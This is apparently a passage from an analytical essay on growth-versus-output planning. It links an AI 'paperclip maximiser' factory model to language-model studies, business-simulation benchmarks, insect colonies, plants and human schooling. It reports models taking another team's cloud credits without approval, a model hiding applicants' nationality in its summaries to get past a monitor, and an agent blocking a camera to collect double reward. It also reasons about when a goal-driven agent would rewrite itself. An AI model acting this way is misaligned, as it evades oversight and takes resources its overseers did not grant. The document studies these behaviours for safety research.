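A longer horizon makes m larger and weakens the case for restraint. An agent with five years should refuse a rewrite that has an even chance of changing its goal, but one with ten years should accept it. An agent with 50 years should refuse only if the rewrite is almost certain to change its goal.

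The result is different if every round of improvement puts the goal at risk again. Suppose each round doubles capacity and has a 90% chance of keeping the goal. After ten rounds, the agent has 1,024 times its original capacity but only a 35% chance of still having its goal, so its average capacity for pursuing that goal is about 357 times what it was. If each round had only a 40% chance of keeping the goal, that average would fall to about 11% of the original. A later deadline wouldn't help then, because qm is 0.8 in every round, and the average shrinks whenever qm is below 1.

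Salib's argument is therefore strongest if each improvement puts the AI's goal at risk again and brings only a modest gain. It is weaker if the AI can learn from one risky step how to make later ones safe. The argument also doesn't rule out improvements that hardly threaten the goal. For example, faster hardware that raises output by 50% with a 99% chance of keeping the goal is a better choice than retraining that doubles output with a 70% chance of keeping it.

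A patient agent also has a reason to work on alignment before it improves itself, as Salib expects. Suppose it could raise the chance of keeping its goal from 50% to 90% by studying the problem first. If its capacity could grow at a rate of 0.5 a year without limit, the study would be worth a delay of up to about 14 months, after which the lost growth would outweigh the added safety. If capacity soon reached a ceiling and the deadline was 1,000 years away, the study would be worth a delay of more than 400 years. A long horizon can thus make an agent more willing to risk self-improvement if it must act now, but also more willing to wait if waiting reduces the risk.

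The agent should be more cautious if each extra paperclip counts for less than the one before. If it valued the final total by its square root, the ten-year rewrite would need a 30% chance of success instead of 9%. An agent whose owner wants only 10,000 paperclips in ten years can make them without improving itself, so it has no reason to accept even a one-in-a-million risk of losing its goal.

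## Experiments with artificial agents

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues tested how discounting affects whether an agent prepares for a later reward (*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, 2017). Their simulated agent chooses between two actions at every step. One gives a reward of 4 immediately and returns the agent to the start. The other gives nothing the first five times in a row and 1,000 the sixth time. Over 200 steps, an agent that always takes the 4 collects 792, while one that always works towards the 1,000 collects 33,000.

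The agent has an exact model of this world. It searches possible sequences of actions, up to seven or ten steps ahead, and picks the one with the highest discounted reward. Lamont and colleagues tested it with three kinds of discounting in turn.

| Discounting | Weight of a reward | Behaviour | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric | each step counts g times as much as the one before | takes the 4 if g is 0.4 or less | 792 |
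| | | works towards the 1,000 if g is 0.6 or more | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | 1/(1 + κt) for a reward t steps away | always plans to leave for the 1,000 and never does | 792 |
| Power | 1/t^1.01 for a reward at step t of the agent's life | takes the 4 for about 100 steps, then gradually turns to the 1,000 | 15,412 |

At each of 200 steps, the hyperbolic agent planned to take the 4 once more and then spend six steps earning the 1,000. It broke the plan every time, because at the next step it made the same plan again.

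The power-discounting agent became more patient with age while still following its earlier plans. A reward five steps away counts about a sixth as much as an immediate one at step 1, and about 95% as much at step 100.

The simulation shows these patterns clearly, but its numbers don't match the printed formulas. With geometric discounting, a perfect planner would work towards the reward of 1,000 whenever g was above about 0.36, but the simulated agent took the reward of 4 at 0.4 and wavered at 0.5. With power discounting, a perfect planner would work towards the 1,000 from the first step. The search method may cause the mismatch, since it samples sequences of actions and few random sequences contain six preparation steps in a row.

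That doesn't explain the hyperbolic results. A larger κ should make the agent less patient, but it took the 4 at every κ from 1 to 1.8 and became patient above that. If the current step counts in full, a perfect planner using the printed formula would leave immediately at every κ in the experiment, and would procrastinate only above about 8. So hyperbolic discounting can cause endless postponement in this world, but the experiment doesn't reliably show how steep the discounting has to be.

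### Three different horizons

The discount function is part of the simulated agent's goal, while the depth of its search limits how far ahead it can plan. If the search covered only five steps, even an agent that did not discount later rewards would keep taking the reward of 4 forever, because it would never find the 1,000. A system that learns also has a training horizon, which is how long after an action its effects still count in training.

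It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether its goal has a short horizon or it can't plan far ahead. Suppose the factory's agent wants to make as many paperclips as possible in ten years, with k at 0.5. If it can plan less than two years ahead, it produces from the start and makes 10,000 paperclips, just like an agent that cares only about the next month. If it can plan three years ahead, the deadline comes within its planning range at year 7. It reinvests until year 8, then switches to production and makes 109,200 paperclips, as many as it would if it could plan further ahead.

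*Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) considers agents that choose experiments by how much they expect to learn, relative to the cost, within a fixed number of steps. However large that number is, some problems require the agent to first build something that takes one step longer, so it has no reason to begin. The result doesn't cover agents that separately value capabilities they will use later, as the factory's agent does with its shadow value.

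A short training horizon doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour either. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting text one small piece at a time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that these models can still write coherent paragraphs.

### Money now or money later

Psychologists measure people's patience by offering them a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a standard questionnaire of 27 such choices and found hyperbolic discount rates below 0.005 a day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, money 100 days away counts at least 67% as much as money today for the models, and about 43% as much for people.

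These answers don't show that the models have patient goals. A model that picks the larger sum neither waits for the money nor receives it, and may be repeating financial advice from its training text. The preferences also varied with the context. Asking the models to reason step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran a test that varied little besides the time horizon stated in the goal. They had Qwen3-4B, a small model, choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the stated deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive before it, but the model still chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the two options.

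Of the 30 models in this test, only the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and two versions of GPT-5.4 chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a simple rule that failed with longer deadlines. To pass, a model only had to recognise that money arriving after the deadline was worthless. The factory's agent needs to recognise that the same is true of capacity, but it also has to work out when to stop building capacity, which no question in the test required.

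Prompts can also change a model's apparent patience. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, compared models' choices under future-oriented and present-oriented prompts. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards under the future-oriented ones. Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted Qwen3-4B's preference by altering its internal activity while it ran, leaving the prompt unchanged. The strongest usable setting multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4.

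Such interventions don't always have orderly effects. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models a choice between a sum today and $25, $55 or $85 later, and tried to steer them towards sadness. Under this steering, several models no longer showed the expected tendency to wait more often as the gain from waiting rose relative to the delay.

### Companies that spend before they earn

Business simulations come closer to the factory problem, because the agent has to pay for growth. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had language models run a simulated software company for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the model is scored only on the company's cash at the end. Advertising and product development cost money at once but may take weeks to bring any in. If the company's cash falls below zero, the run ends.

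Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, with three runs each. Only three models had a run that ended with more than $1 million.

| Agent | Cash at the end of its best run | Bankrupt runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |
| Simple program with fixed rules | $15.8 million | – |

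The simple program kept its prices fixed and concentrated its spending on a few groups of customers. Chen and colleagues had tried many settings for it and kept the best, which gave it an advantage. They roughly estimate that a company could make as much as $2.2 billion.

Two of the three successful runs resemble the factory's plan of growing first and harvesting later. Claude Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base, which fell to zero partway through the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol ran its customer base down to zero by day 420. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base into the final week. Letting customers go can make sense when only the final cash counts, but it is unclear whether these models did it at the right time because nobody has worked out when the company should stop investing.

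Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days to see whether the models would behave differently. No model finished above its starting balance, and they conclude that the models are weak even at short-term goals. That may be right, but some spending might not pay off within 50 days. The final balances also don't show whether the models invested less than in the long simulation, as the factory's agent would.

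This comparison changed both the instruction and the company's actual lifetime. Isolating the effect of the wording would require giving the same model the same 500-day company and asking for as much cash as possible by day 50 in some runs and by day 500 in others. When the model stopped investing would show whether it adapted its plan to the goal. No experiment seems to have done this.

Other simulations also test how well a model runs a business more than when it chooses to invest. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), eleven models managed a company's finances, and only 16% of runs survived all 132 months. Larger models did not reliably do better. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), where a model runs a vending machine, even the best models sometimes failed to sell a single item.

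*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents a network of 20 vending machines for 180 days. Four of the agents did worse than a program with fixed rules for managing stock. The agents had to pay for stock days before they could sell it, but they couldn't buy more machines, so their capacity could hardly grow. The score also counted unsold stock at its purchase price, so buying too much near the end barely lowered it.

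The software a model runs in also affects its results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in *CEO-Bench* and took fewer actions per simulated day when they ran inside Claude Code and Codex, two programs for coding agents. A model that does badly in these simulations may therefore give enough weight to later results but be unable to carry out its plan.

### Building the largest factory

Factorio is a computer game about mining ore, building machines and researching technologies that speed up production. In *Factorio Learning Environment*, Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025) told six language models to "build the largest factory possible" and gave each of them 5,000 steps. The score was the total value of everything the factory produced.

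The stronger models invested in research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet built a laboratory, supplied it with materials and reached a median score of about 293,000. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 55,000 and never built a production line with more than three parts. The difference in investment may reflect ability more than patience, since a model that can't build a working production line has little to invest. The models date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

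The instruction also asked for a large factory, so the models had no reason to stop building it. To test the choice between producing now and improving first in the factory problem, Hopkins and colleagues would have had to ask the models to make as much of some final product as possible by a deadline.

### Taking resources without permission

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether language models break rules to gain something useful for many goals, such as resources or protection from shutdown. They designed seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud computing account is about to exceed its budget. The model can scale down services and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without approval.

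Ten models did every task three times in each of eight versions. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

Unlike the factory problem, each of these tasks has an end state that counts as success, so the model has no reason to take more than it needs. It also uses what it acquires to complete the current task instead of building up capacity for later. A model could score zero on this test and still reinvest everything when told to maximise paperclips, because expanding a factory needn't break any rules. Earlier tests, such as InstrumentalEval, measure such intermediate goals more directly, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues consider InstrumentalEval narrow.

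Language models now do much of the work in AI research, including research on their own successors. This shows that they can help to improve AI systems. Because they do it at their developers' direction, it isn't evidence that they would choose to do so to serve a goal of their own.

### Training with a short horizon

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its actions. Training usually also credits each action with later rewards, so the system can learn long strategies. Some of these strategies earn a high reward in a way the designers did not want, which is known as reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues try to prevent multi-step reward hacking with a method called MONA. It credits each action only with its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

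This resembles giving a short-sighted factory agent a reward for each unit of capacity it adds, equal to the shadow value from the ten-year plan, except that the overseer has to estimate that value. If the estimate is always half the true value, the agent switches to production at year 6.6 rather than year 8 and makes about 92,400 paperclips instead of 109,200. If it is always twice the true value, the agent switches at year 9 and makes about 90,000. So even a rough estimate can lead to a fairly good plan.

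Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how thorough they were. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned a lower reward, but its code did better on separate, more thorough tests.

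In another environment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to accept or reject them. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, without alerting a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

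The remaining environment was a grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent optimising over many steps blocked the camera with one box so that it could push both in and collect two rewards. Here Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimisation horizon directly. With perfect approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task as intended, but with longer horizons it blocked the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons it still did so without cheating.

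The overseer has to judge an action without seeing its results. In the loan task, the researchers also based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The model being trained then learned to pass the nationality to this copy, and the cheating returned.

MONA changes what training rewards, but it doesn't limit how far ahead a system can plan or guarantee that its goals are short-term. A system could still pursue a long scheme for reasons that didn't come from this training. The system also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about how useful its actions are.

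The evidence comes from small tests. Both language-model environments have only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

The main drawback of MONA is that the system won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. They expect that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Their experiments don't measure this drawback, because the long strategies that MONA prevented were all forms of cheating. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, but think it could be worth using despite this drawback for much more capable systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

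## Growth before output in organisms and people

Many wasps, bumblebees and sweat bees live in colonies that last a single season. A queen founds the nest in spring, and the colony can then raise either workers, which gather food for more offspring, or young queens and males, which do no work. Only the young queens survive the winter to found new colonies. The colony therefore faces the same problem as the factory, with workers as its capacity, young queens and males as its output, and the end of the season as its deadline.

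Insect colonies that time the switch from growth to reproduction well leave more descendants, so natural selection can bring their behaviour close to the best plan without any insect having to work it out. If real colonies follow this plan, that is evidence that the model describes what an optimising process arrives at. It isn't evidence that an AI would follow the same plan, because training differs from natural selection and may give the AI other goals.

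### Workers first, queens later

Macevicz and Oster (1976), in *Modeling social insect populations II*, applied optimal control to such colonies. Let w be the number of workers, c the number of offspring each worker can provide for per day, and μ the rate at which workers die. If the colony puts a share u of its effort into raising workers, their number changes at the rate

w' = (cu − μ)w,

and the colony produces queens and males at the rate c(1 − u)w. The best plan yields the most queens and males by the end of the season.

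These are the equations for a factory that wears out, with c as the growth rate and μ as the rate of wear. The best plan is again bang-bang. The colony should raise only workers until

−ln(1 − μ/c)/μ

before the end of the season, and then only queens and males.

Mitesser and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*, estimated these rates for the sweat bee *Lasioglossum malachurum* near Würzburg, Germany. A worker provides for about 0.15 offspring a day and has a 5% chance of dying each day. The formula puts the switch about eight days before the end of a season of 50 foraging days. The model predicts about 40 queens and males per colony, which is typical for the area.

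The timing fits the model less well. A thesis on the same model, *Optimal time-energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects*, reports a sudden switch in two species of wasp, *Polistes fuscatus* and *Vespa orientalis*. But field biologists have found a gradual change in several other wasps, bumblebees and sweat bees. Five colonies of *L. malachurum* observed daily raised workers and reproductive offspring together for about 11 days, which is longer than the whole production phase in the formula.

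### When a plant should stop growing leaves

Annual plants have a similar choice between leaves and seeds. Cohen (1971), in *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited*, asked how a plant should divide the products of photosynthesis to produce the most seed by the end of a season of known length. The best plan is to grow only leaves, stems and roots at first, and then switch entirely to seeds.

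Suppose each gram of leaf produces R grams of new material a day, and leaves make up a share L of the plant's body, excluding seeds. If the plant grows by a gram instead of making a gram of seed, it adds L grams of leaf, which produce RL grams a day. The growth rate is therefore RL, and the plant should switch from growth to seed 1/(RL) days before the end of the season, as the factory switches 1/k before its deadline. If R is 0.1 and L is 0.5, that is 20 days.

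Many plants can also move material from their leaves into their seeds at the end. If a plant can recover a share r of its leaf weight (r is not a discount rate here), it should switch r/R days later. Recovering half the leaf weight would shorten the production phase in the example from 20 days to 15.

Fox (1992), in *Annual Plant Life Histories and the Paradigm of Resource Allocation*, argues that the prediction of separate phases follows from treating growth and reproduction as independent functions. This assumption is questionable for plants. Green seed pods, for example, can photosynthesise, so a plant that starts to make seeds doesn't give up all further growth in capacity.

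### Seasons of uncertain length

Frost or drought can end a season early, and biologists have often used this to explain why plants shift gradually from growth to seeds. Cohen found that if the length of the season is random, the best shift is gradual, and takes longer the more the length varies. King and Roughgarden (1982), in *Graded allocation between vegetative and reproductive growth for annual plants*, also derived gradual plans for seasons of random length.

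An uncertain deadline doesn't by itself lead to a gradual plan. Amir and Cohen (1990), in *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction of annual plants*, found that an abrupt switch is still best in a random environment if selection maximises average yearly seed yield. The chance that the season lasts until a given day then weights the seeds made that day, much as a hazard does in the factory.

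But the average is the wrong measure when a whole population has the same good and bad years, because numbers multiply from one year to the next. If each plant leaves 10 descendants every year, its line grows a hundredfold in two years. If it leaves 1 in a bad year and 25 in a good one, the average is higher, at 13, but the line grows only 25-fold over one of each. A single year without seeds ends the line, unless some older seeds are still in the soil. Selection over many years therefore favours the highest geometric mean yield, or equivalently the highest average logarithm of the yield.

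The difference is large in the factory. Suppose its deadline is equally likely to be five or ten years away, and the agent will find out which at the end of year 5. Capacity starts at 1,000 paperclips a year and k is 0.5.

| What the agent maximises | Production phases | Total if the deadline is year 5 | Total if it is year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average total | years 8 to 10 | 0 | about 109,200 |
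| Geometric mean of the total | years 3.9 to 5, then years 8 to 10 | about 7,800 | about 70,000 |

The paperclip maximiser ignores the early deadline and accepts a 50% chance of making nothing. An agent that maximises the geometric mean makes some paperclips before year 5, then resumes growing if the deadline turns out to be later. Natural selection can thus produce organisms that are more cautious than a maximiser with the same capacity and the same uncertain deadline.

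Mitesser and colleagues tested whether uncertain seasons could explain the 11 days of mixed production in *L. malachurum*. They lacked long records of the bees' seasons, so they used six substitutes, such as daily temperatures and the time between the first coltsfoot flowers and the grape harvest. All six varied by 10% or less from year to year, which suggests a standard deviation of about five days in a 50-day season.

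They then computed the plan with the highest geometric mean. If every season length within a range was equally likely, the best plan was still to switch abruptly, but earlier. If season lengths followed a bell curve, the best plan was to produce workers alongside queens and males for less than five days. Uncertainty about the season's length therefore explains at most half of the overlap.

An abrupt switch already gives some protection, because the colony produces only queens and males for several days before the expected end. By the formula, a season that ends five days early leaves a colony with about 42% of its usual output. This protection is weaker for a colony that grows quickly. If the workers were twice as productive, the production phase would last only 3.6 days, and the colony would produce no queens or males in a season that ended five days early. A fast-growing factory has the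 same weakness, since it starts production closer to its deadline.

A gradual plan was best only when the length of the season varied widely. If all lengths within that wide range were equally likely, the best plan began with a short burst of queens and males, continued with a mixture of workers, queens and males, and ended with queens and males alone. Like the factory's early production phase, the burst secures some output in case the end comes early.

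### Other reasons for a gradual change

Mitesser and colleagues suggest that workers may become less productive as the colony grows, or that the queen may not be able to lay eggs fast enough. Their first calculations, unpublished at the time, supported the idea that a limit on egg-laying leads to a gradual change.

The control model shows how falling productivity could have this effect. At a constant rate of 0.15 offspring a day, a worker that lives about three weeks provides for about three offspring. If each additional worker contributes less than the one before, then at some colony size an extra worker would provide for only one offspring in its life, and raising it would gain nothing over raising a queen directly. The colony should then raise just enough workers to replace those that die and put the rest of its effort into queens and males. Near the end of the season, it should stop replacing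 workers too.

This mixed phase occurs only if workers die. A factory that never wears out has nothing to replace, so its switch from growth to output is abrupt even if its growth slows.

The colony may also not behave like a single maximiser. Workers of *L. malachurum* aren't sterile, and some may save their strength for the winter and found their own nests the next year, which can help the worker but harm the colony. These explanations will be hard to tell apart until researchers have more detailed records of what colonies produce each day.

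### Learning early and earning later

People make a similar choice when they study or train instead of earning. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009), in *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, use a model in which each year of schooling raises later earnings by the same percentage, γ. If a student leaves school at age s and works until she dies at age T, her lifetime earnings are proportional to

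(T − s)e^(γs).

Suppose each year of schooling raises a person's annual earnings by a proportion γ, and she works from when she leaves school until she dies. If she doesn't discount future earnings, her lifetime earnings are largest when she leaves school 1/γ years before her death. Estimates for Sri Lanka put γ at about 7%, so someone who expected to die at 65 would earn the most by studying until she was almost 51. Discounting at 5% a year would lower that age only to about 40.

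People leave school much earlier, partly because learning has diminishing returns. The economist Yoram Ben-Porath included this effect in his 1967 model, which became the standard account of how people invest in skills over their lives. In a simple version without discounting, x is what a person could earn in a year and u is the share of time spent learning. Skill grows at the rate b√(ux), where b measures how easily the person learns.

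Giving up one more unit of earnings adds b/(2√(ux)) units of skill, and each of these is worth T − t, the time left to use it. The person should therefore invest

ux = (b(T − t)/2)²

at time t, or study full time if this is more than x. Halving the time left reduces the best investment to a quarter.

Suppose b is 0.1, skill starts at 1 and there are 50 years in all. The person studies full time for 15 years, then starts to work while still learning. Learning takes up about 20% of the person's time at year 30 and 4% at year 40, and stops only at the end. With 40 years in all, full-time study lasts 10 years, so in this version each extra year of life adds half a year of schooling. In Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney's model, an extra year of life would add a full year of schooling for someone who knew when she would die.

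### Maternal deaths and schooling in Sri Lanka

This effect is hard to measure by comparing countries, because places where people live longer also tend to have healthier children, who find it easier to attend school. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney found a change that lengthened adult lives without making schoolchildren healthier. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell from 1.8 to 0.5 per 100 live births between 1946 and 1953. Women had about five children on average, so the earlier rate meant a lifetime risk of about 9%.

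The fall added about 1.5 years, or 4%, to the time a 15-year-old girl could expect to live before the age of 65. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney calculate that a constant annual risk of death would have to drop from 1.10% to 0.93% to have the same effect. Such a drop should affect decisions about schooling as much as lowering the discount rate by 0.17 percentage points.

Better hospitals and malaria control caused much of the decline in maternal deaths, and these could have helped schoolchildren directly. But they should have helped boys as well as girls. The study therefore compared 19 districts to test whether girls gained more relative to boys where maternal deaths had fallen further.

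The decline in maternal deaths raised girls' education slightly. Among children aged 5 to 19 in 1953, it raised girls' literacy by about 1.1 percentage points relative to boys', which was about a third of the ground that girls gained on boys over the period. The share of girls in school rose by about 1.2 points. There was almost no effect among adults aged 25 to 44 in 1953, who were too old for the change to affect their schooling.

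The literacy result is not very secure. If there were no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate this large about 6% of the time. Using the older adults as a further comparison group gave a similar estimate, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Controlling for other diseases, though, almost doubled the estimate. Girls may also have done better because fewer of them lost their mothers, but Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney calculate that this could explain at most half a percentage point.

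The evidence on years of schooling is weaker. It comes from a 10% sample of the 1971 census, in which years of schooling were missing for 23% of people, and whether they were missing was related to maternal mortality. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney found no effect until they corrected for the missing data. They then estimated that the decline in maternal deaths added 0.17 years of schooling, or 0.11 years for each extra year of life. The correction relies on strong statistical assumptions, and when they dropped these, the range of possible effects was too wide to be useful.

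Even if the corrected figure is right, it is far below the half or full year in the simple models. Discounting explains part of the difference. Families also had to find the money and a school, and parents had other reasons for deciding how long a daughter should study. A paperclip maximiser would have no competing aims, so the size of the effect in people is a poor guide to how strongly a maximiser would respond to a longer horizon.

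### Education with the Huntington's mutation

Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder that gradually destroys nerve cells, usually from middle age, and shortens life. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compared people who started with the same risk, some of whom turned out to have the mutation.

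People with the mutation completed less education and less job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1, so a 10% shorter life expectancy went with about 10% lower attendance. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney's corrected estimate also implies an elasticity of about 1, but it is for years of schooling rather than college attendance and comes from a much smaller change in life expectancy.

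An advantage of the comparison is that chance decides who inherits the mutation. Growing up with a sick parent could also affect education, but it would do so in both groups. Effects of the disease itself are harder to rule out, because it can impair thinking. If this begins early enough, some people may leave education because studying has become harder rather than because they expect less time to use what they learn.

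### Longer lives but fewer working hours

In 2009 the economist Moshe Hazan questioned whether longer lives explain the historical rise in schooling. He argued that if people studied more because they would have longer to use their skills, they should also have worked more hours over their lives. But he found that for American men born between 1840 and 1970, expected lifetime working hours fell even though life expectancy rose, and the data for Western Europe suggested a similar pattern.

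Matteo Cervellati and Uwe Sunde argued in 2013 that longer lives can increase schooling without increasing lifetime working hours. Their version of Ben-Porath's model accounts for the chance of surviving to each age. They emphasised that much of the gain in life expectancy came from fewer deaths during working age, when people are using what they learned. In their calculations, a realistic improvement in survival could increase schooling while reducing lifetime working hours.

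Schooling can become a better investment even when people expect to work fewer hours over their lives. Suppose people once expected to work for 30 years at 3,000 hours a year, and now expect to work for 40 years at 2,000. Their total has fallen from 90,000 hours to 80,000. But an extra year of school now means giving up only 2,000 hours of work instead of 3,000, and its benefits last for 40 years instead of 30.

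Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney note that schooling can improve the health of a woman and her children as well as her earnings, and that the health benefits may have mattered more to the women they studied. Hazan's objection is also weaker against the studies of Sri Lanka and Huntington's disease, which compare people living at the same time rather than generations with very different working hours.
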